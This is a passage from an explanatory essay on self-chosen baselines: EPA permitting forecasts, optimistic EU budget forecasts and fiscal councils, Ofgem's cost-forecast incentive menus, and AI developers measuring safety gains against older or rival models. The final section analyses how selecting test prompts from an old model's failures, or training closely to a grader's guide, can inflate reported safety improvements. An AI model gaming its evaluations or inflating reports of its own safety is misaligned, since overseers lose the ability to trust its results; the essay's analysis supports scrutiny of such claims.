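While DTE's appeal to the Supreme Court was pending, Pruitt adopted much of the company's position as EPA policy. In his memorandum of 7 December 2017, he wrote that EPA would not second-guess a forecast that followed the prescribed steps unless it contained a clear error, such as the wrong threshold. EPA would generally not sue unless measured emissions rose significantly. Operators could also factor their intention to hold emissions down into their forecasts. Pruitt acknowledged that the 2013 decision allowed earlier enforcement but said it did not oblige EPA to pursue it. The policy relies heavily on emissions measured later, which an operator can keep low by running its plant less.

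A later head of EPA, Regan (2022), revoked the policy in December 2022. Reilly (2022) reported in *EPA revokes Trump-era air permitting policy* that Regan gave no reasons. The policy's practical effect was unclear, because it was not binding and state and local regulators make most permitting decisions. Zeldin (2025) restored the policy on 15 September 2025 in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*. He argued that Regan had offered no alternative and that no court had since resolved the uncertainty.

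The restored policy was still in place in autumn 2026, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026). It governs only how EPA uses its own enforcement powers. States can set stricter rules, environmental groups can still sue, and the Sixth Circuit's decisions still stand.

Operators can also use forecasts of falling emissions to avoid a permit. Since 2020, EPA's rules have explicitly let them subtract reductions that are part of a project when they first test whether it will significantly increase emissions. Environmental Defense Fund (2025), which challenged the rule in court, described how Duke Energy offset emissions from new turbines at its Marshall plant with expected reductions from retiring two coal boilers. EPA (2025) withdrew a proposal to tighten the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it on 28 July 2026. The court left room for challenges where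 the reductions and increases happen at substantially different times, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule* (2026).

In February 2026 a federal court in Michigan ruled against EES Coke Battery, a DTE affiliate, in another New Source Review case and imposed a $100 million penalty, more than fifty times the fine in the Monroe settlement.

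## Governments that forecast their own budgets under European fiscal rules

The members of the European Union (EU) have agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). From 1999, each government sent the European Commission an annual programme with forecasts of growth, revenue, spending and the deficit. A government with a deficit above 3% could therefore claim to be on course to comply by forecasting that the deficit would soon fall. In most countries, the finance ministry that made the forecast would also have to find savings if it showed too large a deficit. An optimistic forecast postponed an expensive obligation, as it did for DTE.

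The limit is part of the Stability and Growth Pact. All EU members accept the limit, but only those that use the euro face sanctions for exceeding it, and the threat has been weak even for them. In November 2003, EU finance ministers effectively suspended the procedure for enforcing the limit during a dispute over the French and German deficits.

### How a growth forecast hides a breach

Suppose a country's GDP was €1,000 billion last year. Its government plans to spend €499 billion next year, and taxes bring in 46% of GDP. Growth in this example includes inflation.

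| Growth forecast | GDP (€ billion) | Revenue (€ billion) | Deficit (€ billion) | Deficit (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | 464.6 | 34.4 | 3.4 |
| 2% | 1,020 | 469.2 | 29.8 | 2.9 |

If the finance ministry expects 1% growth, it has to find €4.1 billion in savings or new taxes to bring the deficit down to 3%. If it forecasts 2%, the budget complies without those measures. If growth then turns out to be 1%, the deficit will be 3.4%, and the government can blame the weak economy.

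One point of growth changes the deficit in this example by about half a point, because the government doesn't cut its spending, which is about half of GDP, when growth is lower than forecast. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found almost the same effect in official data from 33 countries.

The deficit that a government expects without new measures is a projected baseline, and it determines how much the government has to save:

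required savings = projected deficit − limit

Forest developers gain from a baseline that is too high, but a government gains from one that is too low.

Some fiscal rules use the structural deficit instead, which leaves out the temporary effects of booms and recessions. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, warn that this can make biased forecasts a bigger problem, because it requires an estimate of what the economy would produce in normal times. If the ministry in the example puts that figure at €1,020 billion, an actual GDP of €1,010 billion looks like a mild slump. About half a point of the 3.4% deficit then counts as temporary, which leaves a structural deficit of 2.9%. The ministry has used an optimistic estimate to excuse the breach, even though actual GDP and the deficit are already known.

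### How large the errors are

*Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (Jonung and Larch, 2004) compared official growth forecasts with actual growth in the four largest EU economies from 1987 to 2004. Italy's year-ahead forecasts were too high by an average of 0.76 percentage points, Germany's by 0.61 and France's by 0.42. Britain's were almost exactly right on average, even though the Treasury made them earlier in the year than the other three governments. Jonung and Larch estimated that optimistic forecasts had added about one percentage point of GDP to German and Italian public debt in the euro's first five years.

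Both economists worked for the European Commission, which they suggested as a possible independent forecaster. Commenting on the paper, Martin (2013) found the evidence of optimism persuasive but asked why it covered only four countries. He also thought that, except in Germany's case, the paper overstated how much better the Commission's forecasts were than the governments'.

Frankel's studies cover more countries and longer forecast horizons. The table shows the average error, and a positive figure means the forecast was too optimistic.

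| Forecast and sample | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 33 countries (percentage points; Frankel) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, 33 countries (% of GDP; Frankel) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Budget balance, 24 countries with longer records (% of GDP; Frankel and Schreger) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Budget balance, the 17 European countries among them (% of GDP; Frankel and Schreger) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

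Frankel attributes the larger errors at longer horizons to greater uncertainty, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. Booms also made the forecasts worse. When a European country's output was 1% above its trend, its budget forecast for three years ahead was typically too optimistic by a further 1.9% of GDP.

The 3% limit cannot be the only cause of overoptimistic forecasts. American and British budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, although neither country faced the euro's sanctions. On average, both governments predicted that their deficits would disappear, but the deficits persisted.

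### Deficits above 3%

Frankel and Schreger found that using the euro made no significant difference to budget forecasts on its own, after accounting for the state of the economy and the existing deficit. Among countries with deficits already above 3% of GDP, however, euro countries' one-year-ahead forecasts were over-optimistic by 1.7% of GDP more than those of European countries outside the euro. For two-year-ahead forecasts the gap was about 2.2%, with weaker statistical support.

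Euro governments also avoided forecasting deficits above the 3% limit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, only one of their two-year-ahead forecasts exceeded it, yet their actual deficits did so more often than those of countries outside the euro. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries kept forecasting deficits below the limit every year until the crisis of 2010, even while their actual deficits were above it.

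It is harder to show that crossing the 3% line matters in itself, because the countries above it also have the largest deficits. When Frankel and Schreger tested both explanations together, the size of the deficit accounted for the extra optimism in forecasts one year ahead, and crossing the line had no statistically clear additional effect. For forecasts two years ahead, they could not distinguish either effect from chance. The bias may grow steadily with the deficit instead of jumping at 3%.

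Frankel found that in the five years before each country joined the euro, its growth forecasts were too optimistic but its budget forecasts were not. Admission depended on the deficit a country reported, so an optimistic budget forecast would not have helped it join.

### Telling optimism from bad luck

A government that misses its forecast may have been unlucky. Jonung and Larch used averages to rule this out, because honest errors should roughly cancel out over many years. But eighteen years is a short record for this test, and a single deep recession can dominate the average.

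Frankel and Schreger allowed for shared bad luck by comparing countries within the same year. If European deficits in 2009 were on average 4 points worse than forecast and one country's was 7 points worse, only the extra 3 points count against that country. This removes the average effect of the financial crisis, but not the differences in how badly it hit each country. They acknowledge that these differences account for part of their result. Their evidence does not depend entirely on the crisis, though, because larger deficits went with more optimistic forecasts among euro countries even in data that ended in 2007.

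An error is better evidence of bias if the forecaster could have predicted it. For each extra point of deficit, European governments forecast an improvement of 0.47 points over the next year but achieved only 0.17. A ministry could have noticed this gap by checking its own record. The evidence from booms is a little weaker because the researchers identified them using data from later years, which forecasters did not have. They report that using recent growth instead generally gives the same result.

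Private forecasters provide another check, because they face the same surprises but have no budget to defend. Frankel cites a study of Japan in which official growth forecasts made 16 months ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high on average and significantly less accurate than private ones.

None of these tests reveals a ministry's motives. Frankel notes that officials may set an ambitious budget target because they expect ministers to overspend and hope to end up with a smaller deficit than a realistic target would produce. Such a forecast is biased, but its purpose is to reduce the deficit. Incentives can also make forecasts too pessimistic. From 1994 to 2004 Canada overestimated its deficits, perhaps to be sure of meeting a balanced-budget target.

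### Independent forecasts after the euro crisis

Jonung and Larch wanted to take forecasting away from finance ministries. An independent authority would forecast growth, and the law would prohibit the ministry from using any other growth figures in its budget. The authority's head could lose pay after large or systematic errors.

The EU adopted a weaker version. Since May 2013, euro countries have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has either produced or endorsed. These bodies, which economists often call fiscal councils, may not take instructions from the government and must have adequate resources, access to information and the ability to communicate with the public. Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria already had independent agencies that produced the forecasts. Ireland chose endorsement, so its finance department still makes the forecasts and the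 Irish Fiscal Advisory Council decides whether to endorse them, according to the council's *The Endorsement Function and the Memorandum of Understanding* (2013).

The EU revised its fiscal rules in April 2024. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265* (2024) strengthened the position of fiscal councils. According to Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*, the directive's main provisions are standards of independence, compulsory tasks and a "comply-or-explain" principle, which requires a government to follow its council's assessment or explain why it has not. Governments had until 31 December 2025 to put the directive into national law.

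The reform also replaced the old programmes with national plans covering several years. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), a government "may ask" its fiscal council for an opinion on the economic forecast behind its plan. An optional opinion is a weaker check than endorsement, and the bias has been largest in forecasts several years ahead. Larch, Malzubris and Busse wrote in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes* that, under the earlier rules, medium-term plans in several countries remained "moving targets built on faith". The directive's compulsory tasks may offset some of this weakness.

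### Whether independence reduces the bias

Jonung and Larch checked the three countries where independent agencies already made the official growth forecasts. Forecasts for one year ahead were on average 0.30 percentage points too high in Belgium, 0.18 too low in the Netherlands and 0.10 too low in Austria. None of these errors differed significantly from zero, but with so few years of data, a real bias could have gone undetected. Belgium's error was not much smaller than the French government's 0.42.

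Frankel and Schreger used a larger sample of 15 countries, with data up to 2011. Among euro countries with deficits above 3% of GDP, the bias in government forecasts was smaller where a fiscal council published its own budget forecasts, by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead.

For euro members in general, they describe the reduction as more than 2% of GDP. That figure is relative to the effect of councils outside the euro, where official forecasts were, if anything, more optimistic when a council existed. Their estimates imply a smaller reduction for euro countries with a council relative to euro countries without one. For a country with a balanced budget and output on trend, this reduction is about 1.3% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% two years ahead.

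No government in the sample had a legal duty to use its council's forecast. If the councils caused the improvement, they probably did so by making overly optimistic forecasts embarrassing for governments. A minister who forecasts 2% growth faces pressure to explain the difference if the council has just forecast 1%. Austria's government had to justify any such difference publicly.

The councils may not have caused the improvement, because governments chose whether to create them. A government that values honest forecasts is more likely to set up a council and less likely to bias its own figures, so its forecasts might have been better even without one. Frankel and Schreger adjusted for each country's deficit and economic conditions and for the year, but none of these measures how much a government values honesty. They acknowledge that this limits any causal conclusion. They also knew only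 when each council was founded and what it did in 2010, and assumed that its duties had never changed.

Chile is Frankel's main example of a successful reform. Since 2000, independent panels of experts in Chile have estimated the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit is structural. Frankel found that the country's official forecasts were not over-optimistic, even in booms, and the government saved most of the extra revenue when copper prices rose from 2003 to 2008. But Chile is a single country, and here too, a government willing to give up control of these estimates may not have wanted to distort them.

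The 2013 requirement allows a better test because it also applied to euro governments that would not have volunteered. Researchers could compare each country's forecast errors before and after 2013, then compare the changes with those in EU countries outside the euro. They would still struggle to tell whether producing forecasts works better than endorsing them, since governments chose between the two.

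### What stays under government control

When an independent body produces the forecast, the ministry no longer chooses the number, much as forest developers no longer set their own baselines under Verra's new method. When the body only endorses the forecast, the ministry still proposes the number. Suppose a council expects 1.5% growth but will endorse anything from 1% to 2%, because growth is hard to predict. The ministry can then submit a figure half a point above the council's estimate and get it approved every year. That half point is nearly as large as the average German error in Jonung and Larch's study.

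The council would struggle to object in any single year. Even the Belgian, Dutch and Austrian agencies typically missed actual growth by 1.2 to 1.4 points, so a forecast of 2% is well within the range of honest error. The pattern would show only over several years, and Jonung and Larch suggest judging a forecaster over about five.

Either kind of body also depends on the government it checks. It needs the ministry's data on tax receipts and spending, and if the data arrive late or incomplete, it has little time to find mistakes. It also needs funding. The Belgian, Dutch and Austrian agencies were formally independent but received most of their money from the government, and the Austrian agency's role in the budget rested on a gentleman's agreement. A council that expects the government to cut its funding if it refuses to endorse a forecast may prefer to negotiate a slightly lower one in private.

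An accurate growth forecast does not guarantee an accurate deficit forecast. If the ministry in the earlier example has to accept 1% growth, it can still close the €4.1 billion gap on paper by promising unspecified savings or better tax collection, because the 2013 requirement covers the economic forecast and leaves spending plans to the government. If the savings are never made, the deficit will be 3.4% even though the growth forecast was exactly right.

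## Paying British utilities for accurate cost forecasts

EU countries tried to correct biased budget forecasts by bringing in independent forecasters. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, instead let companies forecast their own costs and paid them more if the forecast was accurate. From 2004 it used a formula under which a company that expected to spend £100 million earned the most by forecasting £100 million. The mathematics was sound, but companies kept forecasting more than they spent, and Ofgem dropped the formula from the price controls that began in 2021.

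### Why a price cap rewards a high forecast

The companies that own Britain's electricity and gas networks each serve their own region, so most customers cannot switch to a rival. The energy regulator, Ofgem, therefore sets price controls, which give each company an allowance for its total spending over several years. The first controls under the current system, known as RIIO, lasted eight years, starting in 2013 for electricity transmission, which carries power nationwide, and in 2015 for local distribution. Under these controls, companies kept roughly half of any money they did not spend and customers received the rest, according to *Electricity networks* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

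company's gain = share kept × (allowance − actual spending)

The allowance is a projected baseline. If it is £100 million and a company that keeps 50% of any underspend spends £90 million, the company keeps £5 million. It can earn that £5 million either by cutting £10 million of waste or, without changing the business, by persuading Ofgem to allow £10 million more than it needs.

Ofgem could ignore the forecast and base the allowance on past spending, but the ratchet effect would discourage companies from saving money. Past spending is also a poor guide when networks have to expand to supply electric cars and heating.

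### A menu of contracts

In the 1980s the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how a regulator can learn what a company knows about its costs by offering it a choice of contracts. One contract has a tight allowance but lets the company keep a large share of any savings, and another has a generous allowance but a small share. A company that expects low costs prefers the first because it expects to make savings, while one that expects high costs prefers the second.

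Ofgem's version was the Information Quality Incentive (IQI). Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient costs, and the ratio determined the company's contract. The table shows part of the matrix for distribution companies, from *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on an appeal against Ofgem. Ofgem's estimate is 100, and the amounts are in millions of pounds per £100 million of that estimate.

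| Company's forecast | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of savings or overspending | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 |
| Upfront payment | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Total gain if it spends 90 | 7.95 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Total gain if it spends 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Total gain if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
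| Total gain if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |

Suppose a company expects to spend 110. If it forecasts 110, its allowance is 102.5 and it overspends by 7.5. It bears 55% of the overspend and receives 0.1 upfront, so it loses about 4.1. If it forecasts 130, its allowance is larger and it overspends by only 2.5. It bears 45% of that but also pays 3.9 upfront, so it loses 5.1 in total. Forecasting 90 would also cost it 5.1. In every row, the company does best when its forecast equals its spending.

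This result depends on the upfront payment. Without it, a company that expected to spend 100 would gain nothing from an honest forecast and 3.4 from a forecast of 130.

The algebra is simpler if the allowance stays at Ofgem's own estimate. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a workshop presentation, shows that adjusting the upfront payment to compensate leaves every total in such a matrix unchanged. Let f be the forecast and c the actual spending, both in percentage points above Ofgem's estimate, so that 110 becomes 10. The company's share is s − a·f, where a is how quickly the share falls as the forecast rises. The upfront payment is k − ½a·f², where k is the same for every company. The company overspends its allowance by c, so

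gain = k − ½a·f² − (s − a·f)·c

which is the same as

gain = (k − s·c + ½a·c²) − ½a·(f − c)²

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero if the forecast equals actual spending and negative otherwise. A company that expects to spend c should therefore forecast c. If it is unsure, it should forecast the average amount it expects to spend. This holds for any k and s, as long as a is positive. In the matrix above, k is 1.7, s is 0.6 and a is 0.005, so a company that spends 110 after forecasting 130 loses ½ × 0.005 × 20², or 1, compared with forecasting 110.

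Because the penalty depended on the square of the error, small exaggerations cost a company little. A distribution company that overstated its costs by five points lost about £62,500 for each £100 million of Ofgem's estimate, and one that overstated them by ten points lost £250,000. In the transmission matrix, the share of savings a company kept fell half as fast as its forecast rose, so the penalties were half as large. Ofgem calculated that a gas distribution company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would receive £12.1 million, £0.3 million less than it could have earned. A manager who suspected that Ofgem would use a low forecast to cut the allowance therefore had little to lose by adding a few per cent to the forecast.

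### Forecasts, spending and returns

Ofgem approved one distribution group's plans early and gave it an upfront reward of 2.5% of its planned spending. The other five groups went through the IQI, and their forecasts were between 3.8% and 13.4% above Ofgem's final estimates. The gaps could mean that the groups exaggerated or that Ofgem's estimates were too low. UK Power Networks, which had the largest gap, attributed much of it to information that Ofgem received later and to differences of judgement.

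Comparing forecasts with spending is a better test. More than halfway through most of the first RIIO controls, Ofgem found that companies had systematically forecast more than they now expected to spend. The excess ranged from 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and on whether Ofgem had approved the plans early.

Ofgem had already set allowances below most of these forecasts, but many companies still underspent. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that distribution companies expected to spend an average of 3% less than their allowances, and transmission companies 16% less. Companies also expected high returns for their shareholders. The table gives annual returns on equity after inflation.

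| Source of return | Transmission | Distribution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic return set by Ofgem | 7.0% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Spending below the allowance | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Other performance targets | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Total | 9.3% | 9.1% | 9.2% |

By comparison, Ofgem put the average return on companies listed on the London stock market at 5.25% to 5.75%, although network companies are less risky. Underspending accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the network companies' returns, so padded forecasts can explain only a small part of why those returns were high. The auditors blamed much of the rest on Ofgem's use of old estimates of how risky the companies were, which cost customers at least £800 million.

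Distribution companies also earned part of their return from an outdated baseline. They received rewards for having fewer and shorter power cuts than a target, but Ofgem had set the targets so far in advance that the companies were already beating them when the price control began. Customers got a more reliable supply, but the scheme also paid companies for improvements they had already made.

Citizens Advice, the charity that officially represents energy consumers, estimated a much larger overpayment of £7.5 billion over eight years, within a range of £3.5 billion to £11.1 billion. Its *Energy Consumers' Missing Billions* reached this figure by revisiting five of Ofgem's decisions on energy networks. *Why we don't agree with Citizens Advice*, by the companies' trade body, the Energy Networks Association, objects that £3.4 billion of the total concerns capital costs and that the research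 does not fully count the companies' borrowing costs. It also claims that the RIIO controls will save customers £9 billion. The overpayment and the saving could both be real, because Citizens Advice compares the controls with what it thinks Ofgem should have decided, while the companies compare them with the previous system.

### Padding, efficiency and cheaper materials

A company can spend less than its allowance because it padded its forecast, became more efficient, or faced lower costs than everyone expected for something outside its control. The formula rewards all three equally. Suppose a company underspends by £15 million, of which £4 million comes from better working methods, £6 million from cheaper steel and £5 million from padding. With a 50% share it keeps £7.5 million, although only £4 million of the underspend came from greater efficiency. Of the other £11 million, £6 million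 is honest forecast error and £5 million is manipulation.

Lower-than-expected input prices seem to have added a good deal to companies' profits. New Power's opinion article *Energy networks are making too much profit* cites Ofgem analysis suggesting that materials, labour and similar inputs would cost almost £2 billion less than forecast over the price control. More than £1 billion of that would go to the companies as profit. For the distribution control, companies had to forecast these prices eight years ahead, and Ofgem acknowledged that recent changes in price trends made this unusually difficult.

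National Grid voluntarily gave up about £590 million of its transmission allowances for projects that did not go ahead, and Western Power Distribution returned £77 million for cancelled rail electrification work. Ofgem had no specific process for recovering this money.

The evidence for real efficiency and for padding is weaker. Ofgem told the National Audit Office that companies had become more efficient than anyone could have foreseen, but it also believed they had probably overstated their costs in some areas. It gave no figure for either. The auditors recommended that Ofgem investigate how much companies had overstated, and warned that the answer would depend partly on judgement. As with forest carbon credits, the excess is well documented, but there is little good evidence of how much of it was deliberate.

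### A sound menu with a poor benchmark

Not every company wanted Ofgem to abandon the IQI. Utility Week reported that SP Energy Networks accepted that the IQI had flaws but thought it better than the alternative. Another network company told Ofgem that it had produced better results than having no incentive.

The algebra partly supports them. A company earns most by forecasting honestly, whatever Ofgem's estimate is, but the size of the reward depends heavily on that estimate. In the matrix above, a company that expects to spend 90 and forecasts 90 gains 7.95, and it would still gain 7.7 if it forecast 100. If its costs are below Ofgem's estimate only because that estimate was too high, nearly all of this gain is a windfall. High profits can therefore come from a poor benchmark even when every company forecasts honestly.

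The difference in underspending between transmission and distribution companies fits this explanation. Ofgem could compare 14 distribution networks with one another but only three transmission companies, and the transmission companies' average underspend was five times as large. But the transmission menu also had weaker penalties, and the distribution companies were only halfway through their price control period, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from the benchmark.

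The benchmark also creates a problem for the defence, because the proof that companies earn most by forecasting honestly assumes that a company's forecast cannot change Ofgem's estimate. But for distribution, Ofgem based its estimate partly on a comparison of the companies' plans. The companies told the CMA that when they cut their proposed spending by £743 million, Ofgem's estimate fell by £625 million. They offered this as evidence that the process had helped customers, but it also implies that higher forecasts would have raised the estimate.

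Padding a forecast is profitable even if it raises Ofgem's estimate only slightly. Around the middle of the matrix, an extra £1 on the estimate is worth about 62p to a company. If each £1 of padding raises the estimate by only 5p, the company gains about 3p per £1, and its most profitable forecast is roughly 6% too high. In 2018 Ofgem considered a version of the menu in which the share fell twice as fast. That would reduce the most profitable exaggeration in this example to about 2.5%, but removing it altogether would require an estimate that did not depend on the companies' forecasts.

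Ofgem also changed the distribution menu after receiving the companies' forecasts. It had cut its estimates to reflect lower input prices and savings from new technology, so no company matched them and none would have received an upfront reward. Ofgem then raised the break-even forecast from 100 to 102.9, which raises k in the algebra from 0 to 1.7. This cost customers about £290 million. British Gas appealed, arguing that the change could not improve forecasts that companies had already submitted.

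Ofgem accepted that point but said companies would be less willing to provide good information in future if it removed the rewards after seeing their plans. The CMA agreed that some adjustment was reasonable. It still upheld the appeal in part and reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, a summary by the economics consultancy Oxera.

### What replaced the menus

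Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) announced that the regulator would replace the IQI because companies had systematically forecast more than they spent. A company's share of savings now depends on how much of its plan Ofgem can check independently, for example against past spending or other companies' costs. Ofgem had proposed a range of 15% to 50% for that share. If Ofgem can check £600 million of a £1 billion plan, applying 50% to that part and 15% to the rest gives a single share of 36%.

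A lower share reduces the rewards for padding and for real savings equally. Two network companies objected that the new rule weakens incentives where costs are uncertain, and one said better management might save the most in those areas.

Ofgem also introduced a Business Plan Incentive, a separate reward or penalty for the quality and cost of the plan. Its first proposal would have penalised a company whose forecast was more than 4% above Ofgem's estimate. One company pointed out that the penalty would not grow beyond that threshold, so a company that expected to exceed it anyway could pad its forecast as much as it liked. Under the IQI, by contrast, exaggerating had cost a company more with each further percentage point.

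Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, used menus in its 2009 and 2014 price reviews and dropped them for 2019. The replacement, as Ofgem described it in 2018, had no upfront payment and gave a company a larger share of savings if it forecast lower costs. With Ofwat's estimate at 100, a company that expected to spend 90 would keep 6 if it said so and 6.5 if it forecast 80. One that expected to spend 110 would lose 6 if it said so but only 5 if it forecast 100 or less. An honest forecast was no longer the best choice, and a company never lost by forecasting lower. The new design suggests that Ofwat had come to care more about companies aiming for low costs than about their forecasts being accurate. Ofgem worried that companies might still avoid low forecasts if they thought the regulator would use them to cut allowances.

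The second round of RIIO controls returned to five-year periods. Ofgem had found no evidence that eight-year periods encouraged longer-term planning, and the extra three years had delayed it in correcting its mistakes. Ofgem also linked more of the allowances to published indices, so that a fall in the price of materials would lower the allowance instead of raising profits. But inflation produced another windfall. Citizens Advice's *Energy networks to reap up to £7bn windfall from inflation loophole* attributes it to a rule, since changed, that paid companies more when inflation rose sharply, regardless of their performance.

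Both of the newer tools remain in use. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024), which covers the latest controls for transmission and gas networks, discusses them in a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives". Companies still ask for more than Ofgem thinks they need. According to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending they requested, up from 74% in its draft decisions. For electricity distribution, where the current control runs until March 2028, Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations* reports that Ofgem cut requests by 11.8%. Some of the rejected spending may prove necessary, so these cuts do not measure how much companies inflated their requests.

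Six of the eight companies that Ofgem assessed under the RIIO-3 Business Plan Incentive received a reward. The largest reward added 0.118 percentage points to the company's return on equity, about a tenth of what the average electricity network expected to earn by underspending in the first RIIO controls. Companies now keep a smaller share of any underspend, but an allowance a few per cent higher could still be worth more to them than the reward for a good plan.

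## Comparing an AI model with its predecessor or a rival's model

Ofgem had its own estimate of what a network should cost, although the companies' plans influenced it. An AI developer, by contrast, can choose an older model as the baseline, write the test and grade the answers itself, then report that its new model is safer. It can also use a rival's model as the baseline, arguing that releasing a risky model adds little danger because the rival has already released something similar.

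The argument about rivals appears mainly in safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for further safeguards or review, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

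Claims of progress over an older model often concern more ordinary harms.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed that responses falling short of the company's standards had become 65% to 80% less common. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 from 15 August, seven weeks earlier. OpenAI also reported scores on automated tests and ratings by clinicians.

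| Subject | Fall in poor responses in actual use | Automated test score, August and October versions | Fall in poor responses according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The last column has a different baseline because the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI lists as the predecessor of GPT-5's main model. Their ratings therefore reflect everything that changed between GPT-4o and the October model, not just the October update. If the August version was already better than GPT-4o, the update's improvement was smaller than the clinicians' figures suggest, or larger if the August version was worse.

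The remaining results come from automated tests that other language models graded, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the model's safety-test documentation. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it used to train the model and to track its performance. A model trained on a guide should score better against that guide, whether or not the guide describes what helps a person in crisis. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on this, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

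### How the choice of test prompts can create a gain

Suppose two models are equally safe and each fails on 10% of prompts, independently of the other. A developer gives 1,000 prompts to the old model, which fails 100 of them, and turns those 100 into a test. The new model fails 10 of the 100, so the developer can report that failures have fallen by 90%. But both models fail 100 of the original 1,000 prompts, because the new model also fails 90 prompts that the test left out.

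The false gain depends on how much the models' failures overlap:

apparent improvement = 1 − share of the old model's failures that the new model repeats

If two equal models fail on exactly the same prompts, the apparent improvement is zero. If the new model repeats 60% of the old one's failures, the apparent improvement is 40%. Two versions of the same model probably share many weaknesses, so an apparent improvement of 90% is close to the worst case for this example.

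According to the addendum, OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. Neither test existed when the August version came out, so OpenAI ran both on it later. The August version passed 27% of the mental health test and 51% of the emotional reliance test, so either the tests included prompts it had not failed before or it passed some on a second attempt. OpenAI does not say which models' failures it used.

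Even partial selection can have a large effect. Suppose again that both models fail on 10% of ordinary prompts, and that 70% of the test consists of prompts the old model failed. The old model then fails 73% of the test and the new one 10%, so their scores are 27% and 90%, close to the 27% and 92% that OpenAI reported for mental health. The two reported scores alone therefore cannot rule out that the August and October versions were equally safe, although this example does not show that they were.

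Running the old model again, as OpenAI did, solves only part of the problem. If the old model failed a prompt by chance, it will probably pass the second time. But if a peculiarity in its training makes it fail every time, rerunning it won't change the result, and the test will still miss the new model's own peculiarities.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use. That is a fair caution about how often the models fail, but selection also distorts the difference between their error rates, which a reader could still trust despite the warning.

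The addendum shows smaller gains on the older tests than on the new ones. The failure rate typically fell by about a quarter on the eleven older tests, though it rose slightly on the one for extremism. It fell by 44% and 47% on the two self-harm tests, which are closest in subject to the new ones. On the new tests, it fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. Selection may explain some of this difference, but OpenAI had also worked specifically on mental health and emotional reliance, so one would expect larger gains there.

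The best evidence for a real improvement is the 65% to 80% fall measured in actual use, because two equally safe models would show no such fall. But OpenAI published only the percentage fall, which could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The conversations are also rare and hard to detect. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. The update probably did make responses better, but the published figures are not enough to determine by how much.

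Later comparisons avoid some of these problems. By November 2025, OpenAI had made the two new tests part of its standard pre-release checks. A fixed test no longer singles out the latest model's immediate predecessor, although developers can still train their models too closely to it.

In 2026 OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on a broadly representative sample of real conversations, which were not selected for the older model's failures. It removed the older model's last response from each conversation, had GPT-5.5 write a new one, and labelled the results automatically. Because the older model wrote the earlier responses, this method may miss any tendency of GPT-5.5 to go wrong gradually over a long exchange.

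### When a more capable model looks safer

A model may also do better on a safety test because it has become more capable. For example, it has to understand a disguised request for help with self-harm before it can respond well. A developer that improves the model's general reading ability may therefore raise its safety score without doing any safety work.

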